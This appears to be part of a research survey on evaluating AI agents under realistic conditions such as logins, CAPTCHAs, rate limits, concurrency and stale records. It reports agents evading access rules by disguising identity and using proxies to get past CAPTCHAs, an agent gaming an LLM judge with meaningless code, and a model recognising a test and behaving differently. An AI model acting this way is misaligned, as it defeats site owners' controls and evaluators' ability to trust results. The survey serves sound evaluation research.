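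Across 13 models, average success in the simulated web fell from 89.4% without barriers to 43.7% with them. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. These averages don't measure the effect of a login alone, because they cover all nine families of barriers and the simulated search engine deliberately ranks misleading pages highly. Looking for another copy also doesn't help an agent whose session ends halfway through a booking.

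The study's second part tests realism more directly by replaying recorded responses from 180 barriers captured on real websites in October 2026. Average success was 63.4%, higher than in the simulated web, partly because copies were easier to find. But agents also broke access rules more often, for example by disguising their identity or ignoring a site's ban on automated visitors. This happened in 17.7% of runs, up from 11.0% in the simulated web, and the rate was higher for 12 of the 13 models. The two parts use different tasks, but the results suggest that tests with synthetic barriers may understate how often agents misbehave at real ones.

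### Second factors, CAPTCHAs and bot detection

Many sites require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by email or an approval on a phone. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026) tested this live on Expedia. The agent received the email address and password of a test account, waited for the prompt for a six-digit code, fetched the code from Gmail and entered it. This is about as faithful as a test can be, but it requires an account on each site, a working mailbox and a password in the agent's instructions.

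In one of Jiang and colleagues' test cases, a one-time code expires while the model is still generating its response. The server rejects the code and issues another, and a slow agent can repeat this cycle indefinitely. A harness that freezes the page during the model's turn would hide this failure.

In some deployments, the agent never handles the password. *AgentBay* (2025) describes a system in which a person takes over the browser, types the password and hands control back. The person also completes CAPTCHAs that the agent fails, which takes 15 to 20 seconds on average. Testing such a system requires a person or a convincing simulation of one, and the test should measure whether the agent asks for help at the right moment and resumes correctly.

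Tests that use CAPTCHAs differ mainly in which responses they count as correct. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* asks the agent to solve one, using a demonstration page that Google provides. *BrowserArena* gave agents 220 tasks on Expedia, which reliably blocked them with a CAPTCHA, and recorded how they tried to get around it. The model o4-mini used the widest range of methods, including public proxies and archived copies, which the study treats as a strength. AgentHeal's rules forbid solving the CAPTCHA or using a proxy to evade it, but allow using an archived copy. The same run could therefore pass one test and fail another, however realistic the CAPTCHA was.

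Bot detection is the hardest of these conditions to simulate. A recording can reproduce the page that a blocked visitor sees but not the decision to block, which may depend on the network, the browser's technical traits and the agent's earlier behaviour. Testers on live sites often try to avoid detection altogether. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* captures fresh login sessions for this reason.

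### How much of the cost is missing tooling

On one view, simulating field conditions seems like a lot of work mainly because each team has had to build its own tools. The table shows what a proxy or page script provides and what a faithful test still needs.

| Condition | Cheap with a proxy or page script | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow page | Delays for chosen files or requests | A harness that lets the agent see an unfinished page |
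| Pop-up | A real window that the agent can close | Varied designs, and memory of earlier choices |
| Expired session | A refusal after a set number of requests | A server that accepts a new login, and a test account |
| Second factor | A page that asks for a code | A mailbox, a phone or a simulated person |
| CAPTCHA | A recorded or demonstration challenge | A person, or a rule that rewards asking for one |
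| Bot detection | A recorded refusal | The site's own detector, and therefore its consent |

For slow pages and pop-ups, the tooling view is largely right. One proxy worked with three existing benchmarks without needing their source code. However, some programs reject the extra certificate, and some company networks or restricted containers interfere with the proxy. A proxy also detects requests but not clicks, so PrimBench makes changes in four places: the starting data, the server's records, the network and the page itself. For example, a click that does nothing has to be simulated in the page because it may never produce a request.

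Expired sessions are probably easier to simulate than their rarity in benchmarks suggests. A tester who runs the website can delete the session record or shorten the time limit. The site's own login code then produces the real behaviour, including any defects like those in the learning platform. On a live site, a proxy could remove the session cookie from a request, though the site might treat the agent as a new visitor instead of one whose session has expired. Both methods need a test account, but neither takes weeks to set up.

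Second-factor logins can be partly simulated. A replica email service could receive the codes, and a simple rule could approve a login after 20 seconds in place of a person. This would test whether the agent waits, finds the code and returns to its task. It would not show how a particular bank or airline responds to an unfamiliar device, because that depends on secrets and security rules that the company has good reason to withhold.

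Better tools don't remove the main obstacle to simulating bot detection. A tester can install a detector on a private site, but the result applies only to that detector in that configuration. Testing a live site's defences without permission may break its terms, and the site can change those defences at any time. The owner's consent would make the test legitimate, but the owner might then exempt the tester's agent from the checks that other agents face.

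## Whether rate limits, concurrency and drifting state can be simulated faithfully

A tester can reproduce rate limits, shared data and ageing records on private systems, so these conditions avoid the problem of consent that bot detection raises. A harness can return the text of a bad response at any moment, but these conditions are hard to script because a faithful test needs a running clock, a second actor or a history. Whether a service refuses a call for exceeding a quota depends on how many calls arrived in the last minute, whether a flight has sold out depends on other customers, and whether a saved note is still true depends on what has changed since the agent wrote it.

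### Ten calls a minute

Suppose a service allows ten calls in any 60 seconds, and a task needs 30. Even an agent that works instantly needs at least two minutes, because it can make only ten calls at the start, ten more after one minute and the last ten after two. Three such agents sharing one key need 90 calls, or nine batches of ten, so the last batch can't go out until at least eight minutes after the start.

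The way the agents share the quota also matters. If they work one after another, they finish after two, five and eight minutes. If they take turns, they finish after six, seven and eight. With a time limit of five and a half minutes, two of them would pass in the first case and none in the second, although each agent makes the same 30 calls in both.

A single injected 429 message has none of these effects. It costs the agent one retry.

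Some tests reject calls at random. In *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents fill gaps in a schedule, such as a course timetable, using tools that return results from stored files. To imitate network timeouts and service errors, the harness rejects each call with a probability of 10% or 30%. For the one model tested this way, scores fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, and the largest drops were on tasks with many gaps and misleading options.

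That is a sensible imitation of an unreliable connection, and Yang and colleagues don't present it as a rate limit. A tester who used it as a stand-in for one would reward the wrong behaviour:

| Set-up | Average calls for 30 successes | Minimum wait | Result of an immediate retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One injected 429 | 31 | None | Succeeds |
| Random rejection, 10% | 33 | None | Succeeds 90% of the time |
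| Random rejection, 30% | 43 | None | Succeeds 70% of the time |
| Quota, one agent | 30, if it waits correctly | 2 minutes | Fails until the minute is over |
| Quota, three agents | 30 each, if they wait correctly | 8 minutes until all finish | Fails, and another agent may take the next free place |

Even at a 30% rejection rate, the chance of five rejections in a row is about 0.2%, so an agent that keeps trying soon gets through. Under the quota, an agent that used its ten calls at once and then retried every two seconds would be rejected almost 30 times in a row.

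The quota itself takes only a few lines of code:

```
when a call arrives at time t:
    forget accepted calls older than t − 60 seconds
    if fewer than 10 remain: record t and run the tool
    otherwise: return 429 and the time until the next free place
```

The effect of a simulated rate limit depends on how the harness measures time. With a quota of ten calls per minute, if the harness stops the clock while the agent works, old calls never expire and the agent stays blocked after its tenth call. If the clock runs, the model's speed determines whether the quota has any effect. An agent that takes seven seconds per call makes at most nine calls in a minute and never reaches the limit, but three such agents sharing a key exceed it within half a minute. A test report should therefore state how many calls the quota refused.

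### Rate limits in ReliabilityBench

Gupta defines four levels of fault intensity, λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, at which 0%, 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5% of tool calls fail. The experiments used only 0 and 0.2. At 0.2, timeouts and rate limits each make up 25% of the faults, partial responses 20%, and changed data formats and stale data 15% each.

Gupta then tested three fault types separately, with 80 runs for each and another 80 for the mixture:

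| Faults | Pass rate | Failed runs out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 1 |
| Partial responses only | 97.5% | 2 |
| Mixture | 96.25% | 3 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 5 |

Rate limits rank as the most harmful perturbation type, but only four runs separate them from timeouts, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

Even a larger gap would be weak evidence about how agents handle quotas. For both timeouts and ordinary rate limits, the injector returns an error message without running the tool. It doesn't track time or count calls, so the next call is as likely to succeed as any other, and the two faults differ only in their wording. Gupta suggests that agents struggle with backoff (waiting longer after each refusal) and reports that some gave up after a rate-limit message instead of retrying. But this test had no quota to wait for,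 so the result is better evidence of how one older model, apparently Gemini 2.0 Flash, reacted to the words "rate limit".

AgentRobustBench, where only an immediate retry earned credit, has no real quota either.

### A retry storm at 100 conversations

In *ContinuityBench*, a real quota exposed a much more serious failure. Pandey and Singh (2026) tested a proxy that moves a conversation to a second model provider when the first one fails. They work for a company that builds such systems. They ran 100 conversations at once, and one of the backup services was a free tier of Google's Gemini that allowed 15 requests a minute.

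When the first provider failed, all the conversations switched to Gemini at once. Gemini accepted a handful and refused the rest, which all waited exactly two seconds and retried at the same moment, so the cycle repeated. At that pace, 100 conversations send up to 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the quota. The proxy eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

Pandey and Singh replaced the fixed wait with exponential backoff and "jitter", a random addition that stops the retries from coinciding:

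wait in seconds = the smaller of 30 and 2ᵃ + r

Here a is the number of retries already made and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait lasts one to two seconds, the next two to three, then four to five, and so on. They credit this change with ending the crashes, and their final evaluation of 750 provider switches had no dropped connections.

However, they had also replaced Gemini with Anthropic as the backup provider, so the final evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of the new waiting rule. Their settings allow five retries over a total of 31 to 36 seconds. Getting 100 requests through a quota of 15 a minute takes at least six minutes. Backoff would have spread out the requests, but most conversations would still have run out of retries.

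Their planned test already included simulated rate limits. An injector gave each conversation one error at a preset turn, sometimes a 429. These errors could not have revealed the storm, because it required many callers, a shared quota and a rule for waiting. The fault was also in the software around the model, so a test of a single agent would probably have missed it.

### Lost updates

Concurrency can corrupt data even when no call fails. Suppose an agent sells one item from a stock of five while a colleague is selling three:

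| Step | What happens | Recorded stock | True stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the stock | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | The colleague sells 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | The agent sells 1 and writes back 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 | 1 |

Programmers call this a lost update because the agent's write erased the colleague's sale. The shop may now sell three items it doesn't have.

The problem is worse if the tester keeps the answer key from the unchanged task, where nobody else sells anything and the correct final stock is 4. The agent that erased the sale then passes, while a careful agent that checks the stock again and writes 1 fails.

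A better oracle uses a relation that holds in whatever order the sales happen:

final stock = starting stock − all confirmed sales = 5 − 3 − 1 = 1

This works while there is enough stock for everyone. If two customers want the last item, either could legitimately get it, so the oracle has to check that only one of them did and that the agent told its own customer the truth.

The colleague's sale must fall between the agent's read and its write. If the tester schedules it for 30 seconds after the start, a fast agent may have finished by then and a slow one may not have read the stock record yet. A harness can avoid this by making the sale as soon as the agent reads the record. Every agent then faces the same conflict, which is best for comparing them. A sale at a fixed or random time gives a better idea of how often conflicts would happen in use.

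This kind of concurrency is fairly easy to simulate because the tester can use a scripted database write in place of the colleague. It is harder if the second actor has to react, for example by haggling or cancelling an order, because the tester then needs another model or a person.

The result also depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only set the stock to a number, it can still overwrite a sale that occurs after its second check. A tool that subtracts one from the current stock prevents this, as does a database that rejects writes based on an old version. The test should therefore give the agent the same tools it will have in deployment.

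Concurrency can also break the test itself. Pandey and Singh found that their proxy preserved context almost perfectly with five simultaneous conversations, but only about 28% of the time with 100. Their harness kept all the conversation histories in one shared store, where parallel tasks overwrote each other's data, so the backup model sometimes received facts from another conversation. Giving each conversation its own copy fixed the problem.

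### Time that passes while the agent works

Most agent benchmarks cannot create a conflict while the agent is reasoning, because nothing changes until it acts. *ARE* (2025), which presents Meta's platform for building simulated environments, treats this as a serious omission. It notes that τ-bench and SWE-bench pause the environment while the agent is working, so the agent does not have to adapt to new events.

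In ARE, the time a model spends producing a response counts as simulated time. Queued events happen at a set time, at a set interval after another event, or when a condition is met. For instance, a friend might reply one minute after the agent sends a message. The platform can notify the agent about an event or leave it to discover the change.

*Gaia2* runs on this platform. Its simulated phone has 101 tools and 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. People wrote 800 scenarios, of which 160 test timing. In one of these, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. Timing scenarios last at most five minutes.

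The oracle compares each action that changes something with the actions the scenario's writer expected. It requires exact matches for values such as email identifiers and uses a language model to judge free text. It also checks that actions happen in a permitted order. A timed action passes if it comes no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

This oracle agreed with human judgements on 98% of 450 sample runs. But when the group used an early version to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its messages with meaningless code that the judging model accepted. The oracle also treats only one set of changes as correct, so a message sent through the wrong app counts as a failure.

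The scores show how much a running clock matters. "Execution" tasks require long series of changes but have no deadline:

| Model | Execution | Time | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% | 20.4% |

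More reasoning made GPT-5 better at execution and worse at meeting deadlines. In a rerun of the timing tasks that didn't count the time models spent generating responses, GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. A test that paused the clock while models generated responses would therefore have reversed their order on these tasks, ranking GPT-5 above Claude.

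The scores are weak evidence about current agents because the models date from 2025 and response times also depend on the provider's servers. The test harness allowed only one tool call at a time, so the group also checked whether this limit explained the results. Letting the models make several calls at once changed the timing scores by no more than 1.5 points.

The noise tasks are closer to scripted edits, adding random tool failures, altered tool interfaces and irrelevant events, such as spam emails, to existing scenarios. On a smaller set of 160 scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% without noise, 35.0% with light noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. Its retention ratios were 0.76 at the default level and 0.26 at the highest. The rise under light noise is probably due to chance.

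The noise tasks needed no new answer keys, but for the timing tasks, people had to write every scenario, work out the expected actions and their timing, and have others check the result.

### Records that go out of date

State drifts over days or weeks. An agent may have noted in March that a customer prefers window seats, but the customer has needed an aisle seat since an operation in May. Its notes may also contain a refund policy that the airline has since tightened. After several months, the notes may have accumulated duplicates, contradictions and workarounds for faults that no longer exist.

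Suppose that each saved fact has a 2% chance of going out of date in any week. After ten weeks, 18% of the facts are wrong:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A task that relies on three of them has a 45% chance of using at least one that is wrong:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

After a single day, the chance for the same task would be below 1%, so a short test that starts with fresh records will almost never include the problem.

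Testers can simulate drifting state with little work by planting an old note in the agent's memory and changing the database before the run. This tests whether the agent checks a saved fact before acting on it, which is an important skill. But it doesn't test how the agent keeps its own records, such as whether it dates its notes or deletes those it has replaced. The tester also decides how suspicious the old note looks. The stale-data fault in ReliabilityBench is an even simpler substitute for drift, since it alters the result of one tool call.

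### A year with a vending machine

The alternative is to let the agent build up its own history in a long simulation. *Vending-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward, and the agent can also skip to the next day. Every morning it learns what customers bought and whether it has new email.

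The current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a full year. According to Epoch AI, it adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' leaderboard with an average of $15,515 from a starting balance of $500. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

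A separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, adds competition. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three models ran machines at the same location in four games. The models can undercut each other's prices and make deals, so each one's rivals react to what it does, unlike a scheduled event.

These simulations include accumulated records, changing suppliers and, in the Arena, other actors. But an agent's bank balance also reflects bargaining, pricing and luck, and there is no matching year without drift to compare it with. A tester therefore can't use the balance to calculate a retention ratio or to tell how much the agent lost by relying on old information.

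Time also works differently than in Gaia2. An agent that thinks for ten minutes before answering a supplier loses no simulated time, because only its actions move the clock. The choice of clock determines which conditions a test can include:

| Clock | Example | Cost of slow thinking | Quota per minute | Deadlines | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused while the agent works | τ-bench | None | Never resets | No | Only if the tester supplies it |
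| Moves when the agent acts | Vending-Bench | None | Depends on the time charged per action | Only as a limit on actions | Yes |
| Runs while the agent works | Gaia2 | Simulated time | Works like a real one | Yes | Possible, if the agent can skip long waits |

A clock that advances with the agent's actions is probably good enough for simulating a business that makes a few decisions a day, since a few minutes of thinking would hardly matter. It would be a poor choice for testing whether an agent can book a seat before somebody else does.

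### When the agent notices the simulation

Another weakness of long simulations is that a model may recognise them. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, relays a report from Andon Labs that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was taking the test and recalled details from the original paper. The model took a supplier's closure for a set-up and suspected its trading partners were fake. It also placed only small orders, which cost it wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth. Its suspicion makes its reaction to a failed supplier hard to interpret, though it may not explain the low score.

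Testing agents in a real business avoids the need to simulate rate limits, concurrency and drifting state, but nobody can run the same week twice. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents develop their own business ideas and compete for profit in the real world. In the 2026 conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson describes a Stockholm café where the company replaced one AI manager with another. Comparing their profits would be unfair because the first had worked during the publicity around the opening.

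Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, proposes a compromise called forking. The tester copies a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has accumulated, and simulates what happens next. Andon Labs did this with a radio station where an AI presenter had agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. The lab repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

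Petersson reports that agents showed much less awareness of being in a simulation after a fork, especially in the first few turns. Forking looks promising for simulating drifting state because the old records are real and the test is repeatable. But every model inherits the same history, so a fork tests how well a model handles existing records, not how well it would have kept its own.

### What each condition costs

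Stored responses save only part of the run time. In logs that Yang and colleagues analysed, interaction with the environment took 34% of the total time on WebArena and 41% on τ²-Bench, so removing all of it would make the runs about 1.5 and 1.7 times as fast. The model takes the rest of the time, and field conditions can increase that by making the agent take more steps.

The costs vary at least as much within a condition as between conditions. These are rough judgements based on the examples above:

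| Condition | Run time | Engineering | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Minutes of waiting, which a simulated clock can skip | A clock and a counter | High |
| Conflict with a scripted actor | Little extra | A trigger and a new oracle | High |
| Conflict with a reacting actor | Calls to a second model | Another agent and rules for several valid outcomes | Low |
| Planted old records | Little extra | Believable records and a matching database | High |
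| History built by the agent | Hours per run | A world that stays consistent for months | Low |
| Fork of a real history | Little extra after the copy | A real deployment and a way to clone it | Fairly high |

Simulated clocks remove most of the waiting. When an agent in ARE chooses to wait, the simulation jumps from one scheduled event to the next, so simulated hours can pass in minutes. The three agents that share a quota would no longer need eight real minutes. They would still have to notice the limit, wait for the right length of time and avoid wasting calls, which is the difficult part. But simulated time must keep running while the agents think, or a slow agent would gain an unfair advantage.

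Skipping time helps much less when a test needs a long history of agent decisions. The Decoder reports that one run of the original Vending-Bench took about 2,000 interactions, 25 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and five to ten hours. That is 9 to 18 seconds per interaction, so nearly all the time goes to the agent's own work. A faster clock can't shorten the run without removing some of the decisions that create the history.

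Shared platforms can reduce the engineering work. *Gaia2* rebuilt several existing benchmarks in ARE, including τ-bench and Vending-Bench, which suggests that each team need not write its own clock and event queue. Its editing tool also made writing scenarios about five times as fast, but had not been released. People still have to decide how the agent should respond to each change, such as the last seat becoming unavailable.

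A running clock also makes results harder to repeat. ARE produces the same events from the same starting state and random seed, but if the model's provider is slow, a friend's message may arrive before the agent acts instead of after. Testers could instead advance the simulated clock by a fixed amount for each token the model generates. Server load would then no longer affect the results, but the test would also ignore real differences in speed between providers, which may decide whether an agent books a seat before someone else does.

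## Whether robustness to easy perturbations carries over to field conditions

Suppose an airline has to choose between three agents and can only afford scripted edits. The results will help if the agents that cope best with renamed fields also cope best with expired logins and shared quotas. The invented retention ratios below show three ways this could turn out:

| Agent | Scripted edits | Field conditions, case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
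|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

In case 1, both the order of the agents and the size of their losses carry over, so the airline could use the easy test as a forecast. The mix of perturbations would hardly matter, because the earlier weighting formula yields almost no bias when the ratios are equal. In case 2, only the order carries over, so the airline would still pick the right agent but would expect too much of it. In case 3, the airline would pick the worst agent.

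Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the order is the same, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between the rankings under scripted edits and under field conditions is 1 in cases 1 and 2 and −0.5 in case 3.

Researchers in image recognition and software testing faced this question long before anyone tested agents, and they have much more data.

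### Blurred pictures and new photographs

A script can blur a picture or add noise without changing the correct label, while collecting and labelling new photographs takes far more work. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether models' performance on scripted changes predicts their performance on new photographs. They tested 204 models in 213 conditions, all based on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The synthetic changes included 38 kinds of corruption, such as blur and simulated fog, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to pixels computed to mislead a model. The natural shifts used unaltered pictures, including those in ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set with new images.

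A model that is more accurate on ordinary pictures usually does better on shifted ones too, even if nobody tried to make it robust. The group therefore fitted a line to 78 ordinary models and measured each model's distance from it:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted pictures − accuracy that the line predicts from clean accuracy

For example, if models with 80% clean accuracy typically score 68% on the new photographs, a model with the same clean accuracy that scores 70% has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

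By this measure, robustness to corruptions had a Pearson correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2, and robustness to adversarial attacks had one of −0.05. Several models did much better on corrupted pictures than the line predicted, but no better than it predicted on the new photographs. No single corruption predicted all the natural shifts consistently, though brightness changes and blur did better than most.

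Robustness transferred better when the easy perturbation resembled the field condition. One set of video frames was used to test whether a model's answer stayed right from one nearly identical frame to the next. On this test, models trained to resist adversarial attacks scored an average of 6.7 points higher than their standard accuracy predicted. But their standard accuracy was lower, and most still scored below comparable models without this training.

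The correlations for ImageNetV2 may understate the relationship. Even the best of the more accurate models beat the line by only about 2 points, so there was little variation for robustness to corruptions to predict. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural shifts.

### Choosing a better set of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, responded that the choice of corruptions matters a lot. They measured the overlap between each pair of 40 corruptions by training a separate copy of a model on each one and testing how much this helped against the other. They then sorted the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, colour distortions, lighting changes and spatial transformations. Across 21 models, the losses from two corruptions had an average correlation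 of 0.67 when both were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different categories.

The group then built 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs and compared the models' losses on them with losses on five natural test sets:

| Design | Number of corruptions | Average correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, three corruptions from each | 6 | 0.67 |
| Six categories, one from each | 6 | 0.72 |
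| Six categories, three from each | 18 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C, an existing benchmark | 15 | 0.70 |

Spreading six corruptions over more categories helped more than then tripling the number of corruptions. When the group let a few categories dominate a set of 12 corruptions, the average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68.

These correlations are much higher than 0.24, partly because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy without subtracting what clean accuracy would predict. They report that their models had comparable clean accuracy, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101, so general ability may explain some of the agreement. Their advice also did not hold for ImageNetV2, which ImageNet-C predicted better (0.86) than their own best design did (0.79).

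For agents, this suggests that a tester who already renames, reorders and reformats fields would probably learn more from a different kind of perturbation than from a fourth formatting edit. It doesn't show that a broad enough set of scripted edits can replace field conditions. Every corruption in the experiment alters a single still picture, so the corruptions resemble much of what differs between real photographs. Agents in the field also face conditions such as shared quotas, which don't resemble edits to a record.

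### Planted bugs and real ones

Software testers often judge a set of tests by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. A script makes these faults, called mutants, through edits such as replacing an operator or deleting a statement. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared about 230,000 mutants with 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, the study used two sets of tests that were identical except that one included an extra test, which exposed the bug. If mutants resemble the bug, the set with the extra test should also catch more mutants.

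For 73% of the bugs, adding a test that caught the real bug also let the set of tests catch more mutants. Some of this agreement arose because the extra test ran code that no other test had reached. In the 258 comparisons where it reached no new code, the larger set caught more mutants only 59% of the time, and the average gain was two mutants. But in a second experiment with 35,141 automatically generated sets of tests, sets that caught more mutants were also more likely to catch the real bug, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong.

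The other 95 bugs had no matching mutant. Better rules for making mutants could cover 32 of them. The group could find no suitable rule for the remaining 63, or about 17% of all the bugs, most often because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. Mutants were fairly good at ranking sets of tests, but they missed whole classes of bug. Scripted edits might work the same way for agents, as in case 2 above.

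The 73% may not apply to field conditions. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 candidate bug fixes and kept only bugs that an automated test could reproduce reliably. This filter was necessary for the experiment, but it probably removed many bugs that depend on timing or on several users acting at once.

Studies of fault injection give a wider range of results. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) describes more than 3.8 million experiments in three systems. Up to 72% of the injected faults were unrealistic because a program's routine tests consistently caught them, whereas the faults that remain in released software are those that testing missed. *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier experiment on a database system, in which 15% of more than 40,000 injected faults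 were unrealistic. The realism of an injected fault evidently varies widely between systems, and the 2013 study found that it also depends on the fault's location in the system.

Testers often simulate a fault in a software component by making it return an error code, without changing the component's own code. In *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) planted realistic faults inside three widely used software libraries and recorded what reached the program that called them. When a library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted shared data as well, so an error code alone was a poor imitation of these faults.

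A booking tool may time out after it has already made the booking. If the test harness returns a timeout message without running the tool, an agent that retries immediately does no harm in the test but could make a double booking in real use.

### The same edits on two agent benchmarks

Before comparing scripted edits with field conditions, it helps to know whether results from scripted edits even carry over from one set of tasks to another. AgentPerturb, published in October 2026, provides this comparison. Xu and colleagues found similar average relative losses on their two benchmarks, at 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, but, as mentioned earlier, almost unrelated rankings:

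| Model | Relative loss, APEX-Agents | Rank of 10 | Relative loss, Toolathlon | Rank of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.5% | 1 | 28.1% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 3 | 12.6% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.8% | 6 | 11.6% | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.4% | 7 | 55.6% | 10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.5% | 8 | 22.1% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.6% | 10 | 23.6% | 4 |

Across all ten models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.05. The most harmful edits on APEX-Agents were altering written procedures and adding irrelevant material, while on Toolathlon the most harmful by far was removing information from the user's request.

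Chance could account for much of this disagreement, because each model attempted each version of a task only once. On Toolathlon, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1% under perturbation. GLM-5.2 solved four of the 25 clean tasks and Qwen3.8-Max solved three, and that one task explains why GLM-5.2's loss was 55.6% and Qwen3.8-Max's was 40.8%. The 25 tasks were also the only ones of Toolathlon's 79 for which every run finished within the computing budget, so they were not a random sample and may well be shorter than average.

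The same study also gives some support to the idea of general robustness. Xu and colleagues checked whether individual tasks hurt by one family of edits were also hurt by the others. The correlations between families averaged about 0.4, and 58 of the 66 were distinguishable from zero. They were slightly higher when two families altered the same part of the input, such as the tool descriptions.

The failures suggest that noticing a silent error and responding to an announced one may be separate skills. Field conditions require both, so robustness to perturbations that test only one might not carry over. Rewriting a tool's description lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success by 21 points, whereas removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. A missing tool is conspicuous, but a false description produces no error. In 27 of 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent never remarked that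 anything might be wrong. In the field, an agent gets an error when a service refuses its call, but an outdated note in its memory looks like any other note. Text edits that plant plausible falsehoods might therefore be better at predicting how an agent copes with ageing data than how it copes with a rate limit.

### From altered page code to pop-ups

StressWeb allows a direct comparison between a scripted edit and a field condition, because its eight models attempted the same web tasks with altered page code and with pop-ups. These retention ratios come from the scores that Bai and colleagues published:

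| Model | Clean score | Retention, page code | Rank | Retention, pop-ups | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 0.94 | 3 | 0.77 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.78 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 0.93 | 5 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 0.91 | 6 | 0.79 | 5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 0.90 | 7 | 0.81 | 4 |
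| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 0.89 | 8 | 0.72 | 8 |

Spearman's correlation depends on the differences between the two ranks. The squared differences, from the top row down, are 0, 1, 16, 4, 9, 1, 9 and 0, which add up to 40. With n models:

correlation = 1 − 6 × 40 ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 240 ÷ 504 ≈ 0.52

With only eight models, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in five. The correlation would have to reach 0.74 to be significant at the conventional threshold.

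The correlation of 0.52 also depends on a score that may be wrong. The results table lists Haiku's clean score as 43.0, but the paper's text gives 46.7 as the lowest clean score and 54.3 as the average. Both figures in the text fit if Haiku scored about 46.7. Its ratios would then fall to 0.88 and 0.82, its rank for page code would drop from first to last, and the correlation for all eight models would become −0.05.

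This example shows a general problem with comparing retention ratios. Both ratios are divided by the same clean score, so if that score is too low, through bad luck or a misprint, both ratios rise, which creates a correlation between them. Testers can avoid this by running the clean tasks twice and using a separate run for each ratio.

One pair of perturbations is limited evidence, so the next table adds two more StressWeb settings, altered appearance and failed actions. Altered appearance is another scripted edit. With failed actions, clicks and text entries sometimes don't register.

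| Scripted edit | Condition from real use | Correlation, eight models | Correlation without Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | Pop-ups | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Page code | Failed actions | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Appearance | Pop-ups | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Appearance | Failed actions | 0.31 | 0.07 |

All the correlations are positive, which is some evidence for a link. Only the correlation of 0.83 is significant, and without Haiku it falls below 0.79, the significance threshold for seven models.

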